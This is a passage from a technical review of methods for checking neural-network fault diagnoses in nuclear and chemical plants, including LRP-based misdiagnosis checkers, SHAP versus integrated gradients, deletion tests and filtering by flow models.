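1. Run the diagnosis model on the training snapshots and use LRP to trace the score of the top-ranked event back to the readings. Label each pattern with that event.
2. Trace the score of the second-ranked event for the same kind of snapshot. Label these patterns "misdiagnosis". Shin and Lee give the ratio of first-ranked to second-ranked patterns as 1 to ½, which presumably means half as many of the second-ranked ones.
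3. Train the classifier to predict the label from the pattern. Shin and Lee used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.
4. For a new diagnosis, compute the explanation pattern and run the classifier on it. If the classifier's answer is the event that the model diagnosed, the diagnosis counts as trustworthy. If the answer is a different event or "misdiagnosis", it counts as untrustworthy.

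The second step produces errors for training the checker. Kim and Aljundi had obtained these by retraining the diagnosis model many times. Shin and Lee instead compute the explanation the model would have had for a wrong event, as with (8, −5) above, which needs no retraining and yields one example per snapshot.

The patterns for these artificial misdiagnoses will tend to be smaller overall than those for correct diagnoses, because the relevance scores add up roughly to the output score and a second-ranked event always has a lower output score than the first. In the invented network, the "misdiagnosis" pattern adds up to 3, compared with 8 for the correct diagnosis. The classifier could therefore learn to flag small patterns without learning anything about which readings ought to matter. In a real misdiagnosis the wrong event ranks first, so its pattern need not be small. Scaling every pattern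 to the same total would remove this shortcut, but Shin and Lee do not mention doing so. They also do not report how many of the flags came from the "misdiagnosis" class and how many from the classifier choosing a different event.

Shin and Lee argue that showing operators the explanation and letting them judge it could confuse them, because the model's reasons may differ from their own understanding of the plant. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) supports their caution with an experiment on ordinary photographs, in which people had to decide whether an image classifier's answer was right. When the answer was wrong, people who saw a heat map of the relevant pixels noticed 59% of the time, compared with 61% for those who saw only the classifier's confidence. For photographs of dogs, the figures were 39% and 42%, both worse than random guessing. Operators know their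 plant better than most people know dog breeds, but they would also have hundreds of readings to consider and little time. In a related conference paper, Shin and Lee describe the aim as helping operators to judge for themselves when the model is wrong. A label of "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" is quick to read but gives operators little information for making that judgement.

### The 2024 test

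Shin and Lee used a simulator of a generic pressurised water reactor with two cooling loops, whereas the group's earlier studies used the APR-1400 design. They simulated 15 abnormal events at 49 severities each. The events included leaks in the charging and letdown lines, a loss of condenser vacuum and several faulty valve positioners. This produced 735 training runs of 60 seconds, with 55 snapshots per run and 40,425 in total. They added 1% random noise to half of these runs. For the test, they generated another 735 runs in the same way and added 5% noise to them.

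The diagnosis model was right 85.76% of the time on the test data. Shin and Lee report the number of misdiagnoses and the percentage of correct diagnoses that the checker flagged, and the remaining counts can be calculated from these.

| | Checker flags it | Checker lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis wrong | 5,068 | 687 | 5,755 |
| Diagnosis right | about 1,092 | about 33,578 | about 34,670 |

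The checker flags 88.06% of wrong diagnoses and 3.15% of correct ones. About 82% of its flags are justified, and 2.0% of the diagnoses it passes are wrong, compared with 14.2% of all diagnoses. The checker would be very useful to a crew with this model and this much noise.

Each diagnosis covers one second, and up to 55 diagnoses come from the same simulated fault, so the test covers far fewer faults than diagnoses. Shin and Lee do not break the errors down by event, so the checker may catch nearly all of them for some events and very few for others.

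Checking every second avoids the consistency check's wait for a full minute of data, but it produces more false flags. A correct diagnosis that lasts for 55 snapshots would receive 1.7 false flags on average. If these are scattered at random, about five in six correctly diagnosed runs would have at least one. If they are concentrated in a few unusual runs, most crews would see none, while a few would see the warning much of the time. Requiring several flags in a row would suppress scattered ones but delay the warning by a few seconds.

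### How often a flag would be right

The 82% figure depends on a diagnosis model that is wrong in one case out of seven, and plants are unlikely to install a model with that error rate. If the model were right 99% of the time and the checker kept the same catch rate and false-flag rate, 100 out of 10,000 diagnoses would be wrong and the checker would flag 88 of them. It would also flag 3.15% of the 9,900 correct ones, or 312, so only 88 of the 400 flags (22%) would be justified.

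| Accuracy of the diagnosis model | Flags that are justified | Passed diagnoses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 85.76% (the 2024 test) | 82% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 22% | 0.12% |
| 99.9% | 3% | 0.01% |

When 99% of diagnoses are correct, a flag still raises the probability of a misdiagnosis from 1% to 22%. That is a good reason to look at the readings again, and only 4% of diagnoses are flagged. A diagnosis that passes is wrong about once in 800 times. The checker therefore remains informative, but the crew would have to treat a flag as a request for a second look. If they rejected every flagged diagnosis, as happens in Kim and colleagues' automatic re-diagnosis, they would replace a correct diagnosis nearly four times out of five. For even half of the flags to be justified at this accuracy, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 3.15% to about 0.9%.

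The two rates would not stay the same in practice. A model that reaches 99% probably has cleaner readings, so the explanation patterns of correct diagnoses should vary less, which would reduce the false flags. The remaining misdiagnoses may also be harder to catch, because they would come from events that actually resemble each other.

### The 2025 results

*An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI* (Shin, Bae and Lee, 2025) is a journal article on the same method. It uses the epsilon version of LRP, whereas the 2024 paper does not specify a version. As in that paper, a sub-model learns from explanation patterns and flags a diagnosis when its explanation differs from the expected pattern. In case studies on simulator data, the method identified about 80% of the misdiagnoses as untrustworthy.

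The catch rate could have dropped from 88% to about 80% without the newer checker being worse. A designer can usually reduce false flags by accepting a lower catch rate, which could be worthwhile at the accuracy of a realistic diagnosis model. If the diagnosis model is 99% accurate, for example, a checker that catches 80% of misdiagnoses needs a false-flag rate of about 0.8% for half of its flags to be justified. The newer test may also have contained less noise or harder events. The article's abstract gives the catch rate but not the false-flag rate or the noise level, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

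Both results come from the same group and from simulated data, so the 2025 figure only modestly confirms the 2024 one. It suggests, though, that 80% is a safer expectation than 88% for misdiagnoses of the kind these researchers produced.

### Is the check independent?

The 2025 abstract calls the method an "independent verification mechanism". The checker uses decision trees, which divide up the data differently from a convolutional network. But it learns from runs of the same simulator, depends on the same sensors, and comes from the same people who built the diagnosis model. It also depends on that model's weights, which the error predictor of the 1990s did not use as an input.

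In some networks, the explanation contains little more than the readings themselves. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that if a network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the epsilon version of LRP gives the same result as multiplying each reading by the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes with that reading. The results match exactly when $\epsilon$ is zero. In the invented network, while both hidden neurons are active, the relevance scores for a charging line break are 8 times the flow and −10 times the humidity. Shin and Lee's convolutional layers use ReLUs, so their patterns should behave similarly, although the gradient changes whenever a neuron switches on or off.

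This leaves a serious gap when sensors give false readings. Suppose the letdown line leaks again, with a flow of 1, but the humidity sensor has failed and reads 0 instead of 0.5. The charging line break now scores 8 and the letdown leak 5, so the network misdiagnoses the fault. The explanation pattern is (8, 0), with all the relevance on the flow, the same as in a real but smaller charging line break. No checker that sees only these two readings could tell the difference. With 391 readings, others may reveal the contradiction, but only if the diagnosis model gives them enough weight for their relevance scores to change noticeably. If the model has learned to ignore a reading, that reading's gradient and relevance score stay close to zero however much it changes. A checker that used the readings directly could still detect the contradiction.

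Random noise affects all the readings at once, which probably makes the resulting misdiagnoses easier to recognise. There is good evidence that noise caused most of the errors in the 2024 test. Shin, Kang and colleagues trained a similar network on the same 15 events and 391 readings, plus normal operation, and report no added noise. Their network scored 99.98% on 315 new runs. At 55 snapshots per run, that would mean three or four wrong snapshots. The comparison is not exact, because their network was larger and used a different activation function, but these differences are unlikely to explain the fall to 85.76% in the 2024 test.

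The 5% noise is harsher than the 2.9% that Shin, Kim and Lee estimated in 2021 for real plant data, if both studies measure noise in the same way. The noise remedies they tested might also remove many of the 5,755 misdiagnoses without a checker. The 88% is much weaker evidence about a transmitter that always reads slightly high, a slow leak that resembles another event, or a fault that develops differently in the plant than in the simulator.

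An explanation may also look normal when the training labels are wrong. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained an image classifier to distinguish birds from dogs after swapping the labels on 10% of the training pictures. For the mislabelled pictures, the heat maps closely resembled those from a model trained on correct labels, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the explanation methods tested on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical. A bird's outline is relevant whether the label is "bird" or "dog". Similarly, if someone mislabelled a batch of simulated pump faults, the model and the checker would both learn to treat the pump readings as typical of the wrong event.

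Two simpler checks would show how much the explanations add. One is to train LightGBM on the raw readings and flag a diagnosis whenever it disagrees with the diagnosis model. If this caught as many misdiagnoses with as few false flags, the benefit would come from having a second classifier, and LRP would be unnecessary. The other is to flag diagnoses to which the model gives a low probability. Shin and Lee report neither comparison. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) made the second comparison for a different kind of explanation, a small set of pixels that is enough to guarantee the classifier's answer. Wrong answers tended to have larger sets. On two image data sets, set size was competitive with the model's confidence as a sign of error, so an explanation can reveal mistakes and still do little better than confidence alone.

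## Testing whether the explanations themselves are accurate

The relevance scores that a checker uses can mislead in two ways. They may misdescribe the diagnosis model, for example by giving a high score to a reading the model ignored. They may also describe the model correctly but highlight readings that have little to do with the fault, because the model relied on those readings. Shin and Lee tested whether an explanation is typical of the diagnosed event, which doesn't rule out either problem. A similar checker, published four years earlier, is worth examining first because its test included a real factory.

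### Checking a class activation map

Oh and Jeong (2020), in *VODCA*, built their checker around class activation maps. These maps come from convolutional networks. At each moment $t$ of a signal, filter $k$ in the last layer gives an output $f_k(t)$. The network averages this output over the whole recording, multiplies the average by a weight $w_k$ for the class in question, and adds up the results to get that class's score. The map uses the same weights but leaves out the averaging:

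$$M(t) = \sum_k w_k f_k(t)$$

A high value at a given moment means that the signal at that moment pushed the network towards predicting the class. For a single signal, the map therefore marks stretches of time rather than particular sensors.

Oh and Jeong assumed that maps from wrong answers look different from maps from right ones. They tested each map as follows:

1. Collect the maps for all training examples that the network classified correctly.
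2. Train a variational autoencoder on them. This is a network that compresses each map into a few numbers and rebuilds the map from those numbers.
3. Fit two control charts, a standard tool of factory quality control, to the compressed numbers. One chart measures how far a map lies from the average map. The other measures how much of it falls outside the usual ways in which maps vary.
4. Flag a new diagnosis if its map exceeds the limits of both charts, each set at a 1% significance level.

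Unlike Shin and Lee's classifier, this checker learns only from correct diagnoses, so nobody has to produce artificial misdiagnoses for it.

The test used two public sets of recordings, FordA and FordB. For each recording, a network has to decide whether part of a vehicle has a fault. The FordA recordings contain little noise. In FordB, the training recordings come from typical conditions and the test recordings from noisy ones.

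| | FordA | FordB |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 67 | 117 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 65 (97%) | 109 (93%) |
| Right answers flagged | 5 of about 1,250 (0.4%) | 19 of about 695 (2.7%) |
| Accuracy without the checker | 94.9% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy with the checker | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The totals of correct answers can be calculated from the published accuracies. Oh and Jeong report "Type 1" error rates of 7.1% and 14.8%, but these are the percentages of flags that were false, not false-flag rates.

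These are the best catch rates of any checker so far, but the task was also the easiest. Oh and Jeong count a flagged wrong answer as right when they calculate accuracy with the checker. This is reasonable with only two possible answers, because a flag on "no fault" means "fault", but a flag on one of 200 sub-procedures would leave the crew with 199 others. The checker may also work partly by detecting the network's low confidence. The average of a map equals the score of its class, apart from any constant, so a low-confidence answer tends to produce a weaker map. Oh and Jeong do not compare their flags with those from a simple threshold on the network's probability.

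They also tried the method at a company that grinds sapphire nozzles for semiconductor equipment. Sapphire is so hard that the milling tool sometimes breaks inside the workpiece, and the machine does not always raise an alarm. The network received data such as the motor's load and current and the tool's position, recorded once a second and converted into images. It detected faults with 78.4% accuracy, which the checker raised to 87.2%.

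The improvement at the factory is much smaller than the Ford results suggest. If Oh and Jeong calculated accuracy in the same way, the gain of 8.8 percentage points equals the share of all answers that were wrong and caught minus the share that were right but flagged. They do not publish these counts, but the checker would have caught 41% of the wrong answers if it flagged no right ones. To catch 80%, it would also have had to flag about 11% of the right ones.

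Like Shin and Lee's checker, the charts test only whether an explanation is typical, not whether it is accurate.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Two other ways of computing relevance scores are common in research on chemical plants. Both take the change in the model's score from a baseline, usually the plant's normal state, and divide it among the readings.

Suppose a model of a chemical reactor computes the following score for a fault in the cooling water supply, where $x_1$ is the rise in reactor temperature and $x_2$ is the extra opening of the cooling valve:

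$$F = 3x_1 + 6x_1x_2^2$$

Both readings are 0 in normal running and 1 now, so the score has risen from 0 to 9.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. To calculate them here, change the readings from normal to current one at a time, in every possible order. If the temperature changes first, it adds 3 and the valve then adds 6. If the valve changes first, it adds nothing and the temperature then adds 9. The temperature's average contribution is 6 and the valve's is 3. For $M$ readings, the formula is

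$$\phi_i = \sum_S \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\right]$$

where $S$ runs over every group of the other readings, and $F(S)$ is the score when only the readings in $S$ have their current values. With 53 readings, there are more than four quadrillion such groups for each reading. Practical programs therefore estimate the values, usually with a method called SHAP.

Integrated gradients avoid this by moving all the readings from their baseline values $x'$ to their current values $x$ together and accumulating the gradient along the way:

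$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

At a fraction $a$ of the way, the gradient is $3 + 6a^2$ for the temperature and $12a^2$ for the valve. The averages over the whole path are 5 and 4.

Shapley values therefore give (6, 3), and integrated gradients give (5, 4). Both pairs add up to 9, and neither is a mistake. The readings produce 6 of the 9 points only in combination, and the methods divide those 6 differently. Shapley values split them equally, while integrated gradients give the valve 4 because the score depends on the square of the valve reading. Even a correctly calculated relevance score depends on a convention for dividing joint effects and on which state of the plant counts as normal.

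### Two methods on the same chemical faults

The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant published in 1993, is good for comparing explanation methods because the researcher switches each fault on and so knows its cause. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a stripper and a recycle compressor. It has 41 measurements, 12 control settings and 20 preset disturbances.

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to the same LSTM network, which diagnoses chemical-process faults. They averaged the relevance scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began, then rescaled them. In most cases, both methods gave high scores to the same readings. When the plant lost its supply of reactant A, for example, both picked out the valve that controls that supply.

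The scores for faults 11 and 8 show how much the methods can agree or differ. Fault 11 is random variation in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, and fault 8 is random variation in the composition of a feed. The network recognised each fault with 99% accuracy.

| Reading | Fault 11, integrated gradients | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 8, integrated gradients | Fault 8, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
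| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling valve | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Reactor cooling water, outlet temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling water, outlet temperature | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |

For fault 11, integrated gradients and SHAP selected the same three readings. For fault 8, integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling water far above everything else, while SHAP ranked the compressor first. An operator who saw only one explanation for fault 8 would check a different part of the plant depending on which one it was.

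Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be more informative here, because the two readings it ranked highest had strayed further from normal. They expect larger deviations close to the root cause, since the control system absorbs the disturbance further away. This is plausible for the plant, but it doesn't show which readings the network used, because a reading may stray far from normal without affecting the network's output. The plant also measures how much of A, B and C enters the reactor. These measurements seem closer to a fault in feed composition, but neither method gave any of them a score above 0.43.

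Scoring an explanation against the known cause also requires someone to decide which reading represents that cause. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023) reports that SHAP's top reading matched the true root cause for faults 10 and 11, which it takes to be the stripper temperature and the reactor temperature. But fault 10 disturbs the temperature of a feed, and fault 11 disturbs the temperature of incoming cooling water. The plant measures neither, so the "true" readings are only the nearest effects. If the reactor temperature is the correct answer for fault 11, integrated gradients would have failed in the study by Gravanis and colleagues, where the method ranked the cooling valve slightly higher.

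### The deletion test

The deletion test does not require knowing the cause of the fault. It replaces the reading that has the highest relevance score with its normal value and runs the diagnosis model again, then does the same with the second-highest, and so on. If the scores describe the model correctly, the diagnosis should weaken quickly. The result is the area under the curve of the model's performance as readings are replaced. A lower result is better because the area is smaller when performance falls quickly.

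In the invented reactor model, replacing the temperature reduces the score from 9 to 0, while replacing the valve reduces it only to 3. The temperature should therefore rank first, and it does under both methods. The test depends only on the order of the readings, so it gives (6, 3) and (5, 4) the same result. This limitation matters for a checker like Shin and Lee's, which also learns from the sizes of the readings' scores.

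Shin, Kang and colleagues ran the deletion test on their diagnosis model, replacing up to ten of its 391 readings with the values they would have had at the same second of normal running. They compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with saliency maps and Grad-CAM. A saliency map uses only the gradient of the score with respect to each reading. Grad-CAM is a version of the class activation map that takes its weights from gradients, so it works with more kinds of network. Oh and Jeong used it at the sapphire factory.

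| Method | Area over ten steps | Average performance, if 1 is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 9.38 | about 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.60 | about 0.96 |
| Saliency map | 9.96 | about 1.00 |

If replacing readings did not reduce the model's performance, the area would be about 10. Replacing the ten readings that LRP ranked highest therefore reduced performance by about 6% on average, compared with 4% for Grad-CAM and 0.4% for the saliency map. LRP's lead over Grad-CAM was only two percentage points. The researchers give no margin of error and did not test replacing ten random readings, so it is unclear whether the saliency map did better than chance.

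In a second comparison from the same study, the researchers applied LRP to two simpler networks. The area was 9.43 for the network that received the readings grouped by plant system and 9.69 for the one that received them in random order. Shuffling the inputs made a bigger difference (0.26) than switching from LRP to Grad-CAM (0.22). Shin, Kang and colleagues interpret the lower areas as more faithful explanations, but the areas may also differ because of how the networks use the readings. A network that spreads its reliance over many readings loses little when ten of them change, even if LRP has ranked them perfectly. The area is therefore a fair way to compare explanation methods only when they are applied to the same network.

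One would also expect small losses in a plant with so many overlapping instruments, because ten readings are under 3% of the total and the others still show the fault. Large losses can mislead too. No plant would have normal charging flow while everything downstream of it was abnormal, so the model may fail on such a snapshot simply because its training data contained nothing like it.

### The choice of replacement value

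*Quantitative comparison of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2025), a journal article on diagnosis models for nuclear accidents, addresses this last problem. Shin, Kang and colleagues describe a method for choosing suitable replacement values, aiming to find an explanation method that suits such models. The same researchers, at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, had set out the procedure and results in a conference paper, *Study on Quantitative Comparison between Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2023).

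Their model distinguishes five accident scenarios: steam generator tube ruptures of three sizes and main steam line breaks of two sizes. It receives 19 signals over 900 seconds, or 17,100 numbers, and classified 91.6% of 20,000 test cases correctly. The researchers selected 500 cases that the model had classified correctly and calculated relevance scores with integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLift and gradient SHAP. They then replaced up to 1,710 of the numbers, in order of relevance, with either a random number, 0, 1, or 1 minus the original.

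The results depended heavily on which value they used, so they needed a reason to prefer one. A truly neutral value should leave the model with no idea which accident it is looking at. If every number in the input had that value, each of the five scenarios should get a probability of 0.2. Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty and is highest when all the probabilities are equal:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

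The researchers therefore replaced the whole input step by step, in three different orders, and recorded the average entropy. It rose in all three orders only when the replacement value was 0. With that value, the probability of the correct accident fell fastest when numbers were replaced in the order given by integrated gradients. Replacing them in random order had almost no effect. The test by Shin, Kang and colleagues lacked this random-order baseline.

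LRP therefore performed best in one nuclear comparison and was outperformed in another, but the two comparisons used different models and tested LRP against different methods. Kim and colleagues at the institute recommend repeating the procedure for each model, rather than adopting integrated gradients for nuclear plants in general, because the best method may change with the model and the data. They did not test the value that Shin, Kang and colleagues used, the normal reading at the same second, which seems the more natural choice for a plant.

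They also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the test ranks the candidate explanations but cannot show whether even the best one is valid or meaningful.

### A faithful explanation can point away from the cause

In *ABIGX*, Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same explanations. They used 14 Tennessee Eastman faults, 33 readings, and a detector that had learned to reproduce normal readings and flags a fault when its reproduction error is large. To test whether an explanation described the detector, they used deletion and its reverse, which inserts readings into a normal sample, starting with the most relevant. To test whether it pointed to the cause, they used published descriptions to list the root readings for each fault, then checked how well the relevance scores separated these from the other readings.

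The paper's own method, ABIGX, is a form of integrated gradients. Its baseline is a copy of the faulty readings, altered within a set limit to minimize the detector's error, rather than a fixed normal state. A variant alters one reading at a time. The contribution plot, an older method, scores each reading by its reproduction error.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Agreement with the known cause (higher is better) |
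|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.256 | 0.382 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.267 | 0.395 |
| ABIGX, one reading at a time | 0.275 | 0.478 |
| Contribution plot | 0.283 | 0.326 |
| Saliency map | 0.292 | 0.470 |

In the deletion test, ABIGX described the detector best and the saliency map described it worst. However, the saliency map ranked second of the five methods at identifying the cause of the fault, while ABIGX ranked fourth. Relying on deletion alone would therefore have meant choosing one of the weaker methods for locating the fault.

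The scores in the right-hand column are all low. Zhuo and colleagues define the measure as the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve, on which a random ordering scores 0.5. Taken at face value, every method did slightly worse than chance over the 14 faults. ABIGX gave the root readings the highest scores in the plotted example, fault 14, so one convincing plot is little evidence of average performance.

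Part of the reason may be that a model can have good grounds for using readings far from the fault. Zhuo and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier that distinguishes $N$ faults, each of which raises a different reading. The best such classifier gives weight $N/(2N-1)$ to the reading that belongs to a fault and $-1/(2N-1)$ to each reading that belongs to another fault, because a normal value there helps to rule the other fault out. With 20 faults, the 19 unrelated readings together carry 95% as much weight as the related one. A saliency map reports these weights exactly, so it is a poor guide to the cause even though it describes the classifier perfectly.

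Integrated gradients reduce this problem, which Zhuo and colleagues call fault class smearing, because they multiply each weight by how far its reading has moved. If a fault shifts the reading it affects by five times the normal spread, the unrelated readings get only about 15% as much relevance as that reading.

*Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) tries to get closer to the cause of a fault. It uses SHAP to select the important readings, then applies several causal discovery algorithms to infer from the data which readings drive which others. A step like this is necessary because, as Maged and colleagues explain, an unobserved factor may be behind the correlations a model has learned.

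The difference between the two kinds of accuracy matters most when the model's diagnosis is wrong. In the invented reactor model, the real fault might be a change in the composition of a feed. The reaction gives off more heat, the temperature rises and the control system opens the cooling valve. Both readings go from 0 to 1, the score for a cooling water fault reaches 9, and the model diagnoses that fault. Integrated gradients assign 5 to the temperature and 4 to the valve. Replacing the temperature with its normal value brings the score down to 0, so the explanation passes the deletion test. The explanation is faithful to the model, but it should fail a test against the real cause because neither reading measures the feed.

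Anyone can apply this second test on a simulator by looking up the real fault, but a control room has no record of it. As with the failed humidity sensor described earlier, Shin and Lee's checker could miss the error because the explanation may look typical of a cooling water fault. The crew would need evidence from outside the explanation, such as an analysis of the feed.

Sometimes that evidence is easy to find. When the network at the sapphire factory misclassified a broken tool, its map did not highlight the spike in the motor's load. Somebody who knows that a breaking tool causes a spike could see from the map that the network had not used it. This works only if the map is faithful to what the network used. A map that highlighted the spike just because it was conspicuous would have hidden the mistake.

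Neither nuclear study shows whether explanations of misdiagnoses are faithful. Kim and colleagues at the institute excluded misclassified cases, and the model that Shin, Kang and colleagues tested made almost no mistakes. The misdiagnoses from Shin and Lee's noisy test data would be suitable for testing this. The test would have to track the probability of the event the model diagnosed, not the event that really happened.

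## Checking the diagnosis against engineering knowledge of the plant

A checker trained on the same simulator runs as the diagnosis model will tend to accept the same quirks in the data. A checker can also use engineers' knowledge of which symptoms a fault causes, where water and heat go next, and which quantities must balance. It can apply this knowledge to judge the model's explanation, or to make its own diagnosis and compare the two. Researchers have published several such methods, but mostly without reporting what share of wrong diagnoses the methods catch.

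### Matching the explanation to the written procedure

*Consideration on the use of Explainable AI in Operator Support System* (Kim and Park, 2020) proposes a simple version of this check for Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors. The system lists the readings that contributed most to a diagnosis, and the operator compares them with the alarms and symptoms in the abnormal operating procedure. If the diagnosis is based on readings unrelated to the event, the operator may notice the mistake. Kim and Park do not report testing this.

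They also wanted to use the comparison to check the procedure. Experts write its lists of symptoms, but many abnormal events have never happened in a real plant, and the APR-1400 was too new to have an operating history. A diagnosis model learns from simulated runs at many severities, so it may rely on a useful symptom that the experts left out. A mismatch can therefore mean either a misdiagnosis or a gap in the procedure.

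A correct diagnosis may rest mostly on readings that the procedure doesn't mention. A procedure lists what experts expect to see around the failed component, including symptoms that other events share, but readings unique to one event are more useful to a classifier. In their 2025 study, Shin, Kang and colleagues worked through three correct diagnoses that rested mostly on readings outside the procedure.

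| Event | Systems in the entry conditions | Systems with the highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | Pressurizer, reactor coolant system, volume control tank, charging system | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater |
| Loss of seal water to a reactor coolant pump | Reactor coolant pump | Reactor, reactor coolant pump, moisture and reheat steam |
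| Loss of condenser vacuum | Condensate, exhaust hood of the low-pressure turbine | Condensate, low-pressure feedwater heater, essential service water |

Only two of the nine systems in the right-hand column match the procedure. A rule requiring at least one match would have flagged the tube leak, and a rule requiring two would have flagged all three events. Three cases are too few to estimate a false-flag rate, but strict matching looks impractical on this evidence.

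An alternative is to ignore the explanation and compare the readings directly with the procedure. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a design for a control room display that does this. Beside the diagnosis, the display shows whether the plant meets the entry conditions of the corresponding procedure, with the current value, setpoint and trend of each variable. It also shows the results of signal validation, a check for faulty instruments, because a false reading can create a symptom or hide one.

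This check is more independent, because it uses nothing from inside the diagnosis model and its entry conditions come from experts. Cho and Lee describe only the design, so how often it would catch a wrong diagnosis is unknown. It would probably expose a condenser fault diagnosed as a charging line break, but similar events are harder to tell apart. For example, the entry conditions for a tube leak concern the pressurizer, the coolant and charging systems and the tank that supplies them, and a leak elsewhere in the coolant circuit could disturb most of the same readings.

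Operators can often tell a tube leak from other leaks by radioactivity in the steam. Shin, Kang and colleagues group their model's readings under 30 systems and components, none of which is a radiation monitoring system. An operator who checked the radiation monitors might therefore have evidence that the model lacked.

### Following mass and energy through the plant

Multilevel flow modelling describes a plant by what its parts do to flows of mass and energy. A tank stores water, a pipe transports it, and a heat exchanger passes energy from one flow to another. Each function can be in a normal, low or high state. If the flow through a pipe is low, for example, the level in the tank it feeds may also become low. A program can follow such rules from one function to the next without calculating any temperatures or pressures.

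Shin, Kang and colleagues built a flow model of their simulated plant, covering the same 30 systems and components as the readings. The model has three energy flows (heat removal from the reactor coolant, component cooling and electricity) and three mass flows (reactor coolant with its volume control, steam and feedwater, and containment spray).

They gave each of the 15 events a trigger state, which is a change in one or two functions. For a letdown line leak inside the reactor building, the main trigger is a low flow from the reactor's cold leg to the letdown heat exchanger. For a loss of condenser vacuum, two storage functions become low. The program then produces a tree of possible consequences. Each branch is one path from the trigger, through the affected systems, to an end result.

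The program then uses the relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation to choose one branch:

1. Find the highest relevance score among the readings of each system.
2. Add up these scores along each branch of the diagnosed event's tree.
3. Select the branch with the highest total.
4. Show the operator the systems on that branch.
5. Leave out the readings from all other systems.

In the tube leak, the filter removed essential service water, and the display showed the steam generator, the feedwater heater and the pressurizer.

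For example, suppose essential service water scores 0.9, the steam generator 0.8, the feedwater heater 0.6, the pressurizer 0.3 and the main turbine 0.2. A branch through the steam generator, the heater and the pressurizer totals 1.7, while a branch through the steam generator and the turbine totals 1.0. The program selects the first branch. It does not display essential service water, which has the highest score but is on neither branch.

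The display now includes the pressurizer, which is also in the procedure's entry conditions. The feedwater heater isn't in those conditions, but Shin, Kang and colleagues argue that its temperature can give operators a new clue that still makes physical sense. Adding up scores is a weakness of the method because it favours long branches. A branch of ten systems that each score 0.2 would total 2.0 and outrank the branch through the steam generator.

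### The filter can hide a misdiagnosis

The tree starts from the event the model diagnosed. If that event is wrong, the filter keeps the relevance that fits the diagnosis and deletes the rest, which may include the best evidence of the mistake. For example, if the real fault were in the essential service water system but the model diagnosed a tube leak, the operator would see the steam generator, the feedwater heater and the pressurizer highlighted on the plant map, which would look like convincing evidence of a leak.

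Shin, Kang and colleagues remove some of the evidence even earlier, by using a version of relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions. They do this to avoid confusing operators with conflicting information. In the invented leak example from the discussion of relevance propagation, a negative score for humidity, which this version would leave out, was the sign that a charging line break was the wrong diagnosis.

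Filtering is still useful because it can spare the crew distracting information. For example, essential service water was among the most relevant systems for both the tube leak and the loss of condenser vacuum, two very different faults. The model may use it to rule out other events, an effect that Zhuo and colleagues call fault class smearing. But the filter removes signs of a misdiagnosis in the same way as it removes this harmless effect. All three case studies involved correct diagnoses, so they cannot show how often the filter would make a wrong diagnosis look right.

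### Turning the discarded relevance into a warning

A program could measure what the filter removes and warn the crew when there is too much of it. Shin, Kang and colleagues do not propose this, and the numbers here are invented. Let $T$ be the set of systems that appear anywhere in the diagnosed event's tree, and let $R_s$ be the total positive relevance of the readings from system $s$. The share of relevance outside the tree is

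$$u = \frac{\sum_{s \notin T} R_s}{\sum_s R_s}$$

Suppose the model diagnoses a tube leak twice, once correctly and once when the real fault is in the essential service water system. Only the first three systems in the table are in the tube leak's tree.

| System | Share of relevance, real tube leak | Share of relevance, service water fault |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator | 40% | 20% |
| Low-pressure feedwater heater | 25% | 12% |
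| Pressurizer | 15% | 8% |
| Essential service water | 15% | 40% |
| Component cooling water | 5% | 20% |
| **Outside the tree** | **20%** | **60%** |

The filtered display would highlight the same three systems in the same order both times. With a limit of 40%, the warning would appear only for the misdiagnosis.

Setting the limit is difficult because some correct diagnoses also have a lot of relevance outside the tree. Engineers could set a separate limit for each event from simulator runs that the model diagnosed correctly. But if the model always recognises tube leaks from a quirk in the service water readings, the limit for tube leaks would be high enough to accept the quirk, just as Shin and Lee's classifier would. A single limit for all events would expose the quirk but also flag many correctly diagnosed tube leaks. Engineers might therefore do better to use a single limit while developing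 the model, when they have time to investigate, and separate limits in the control room.

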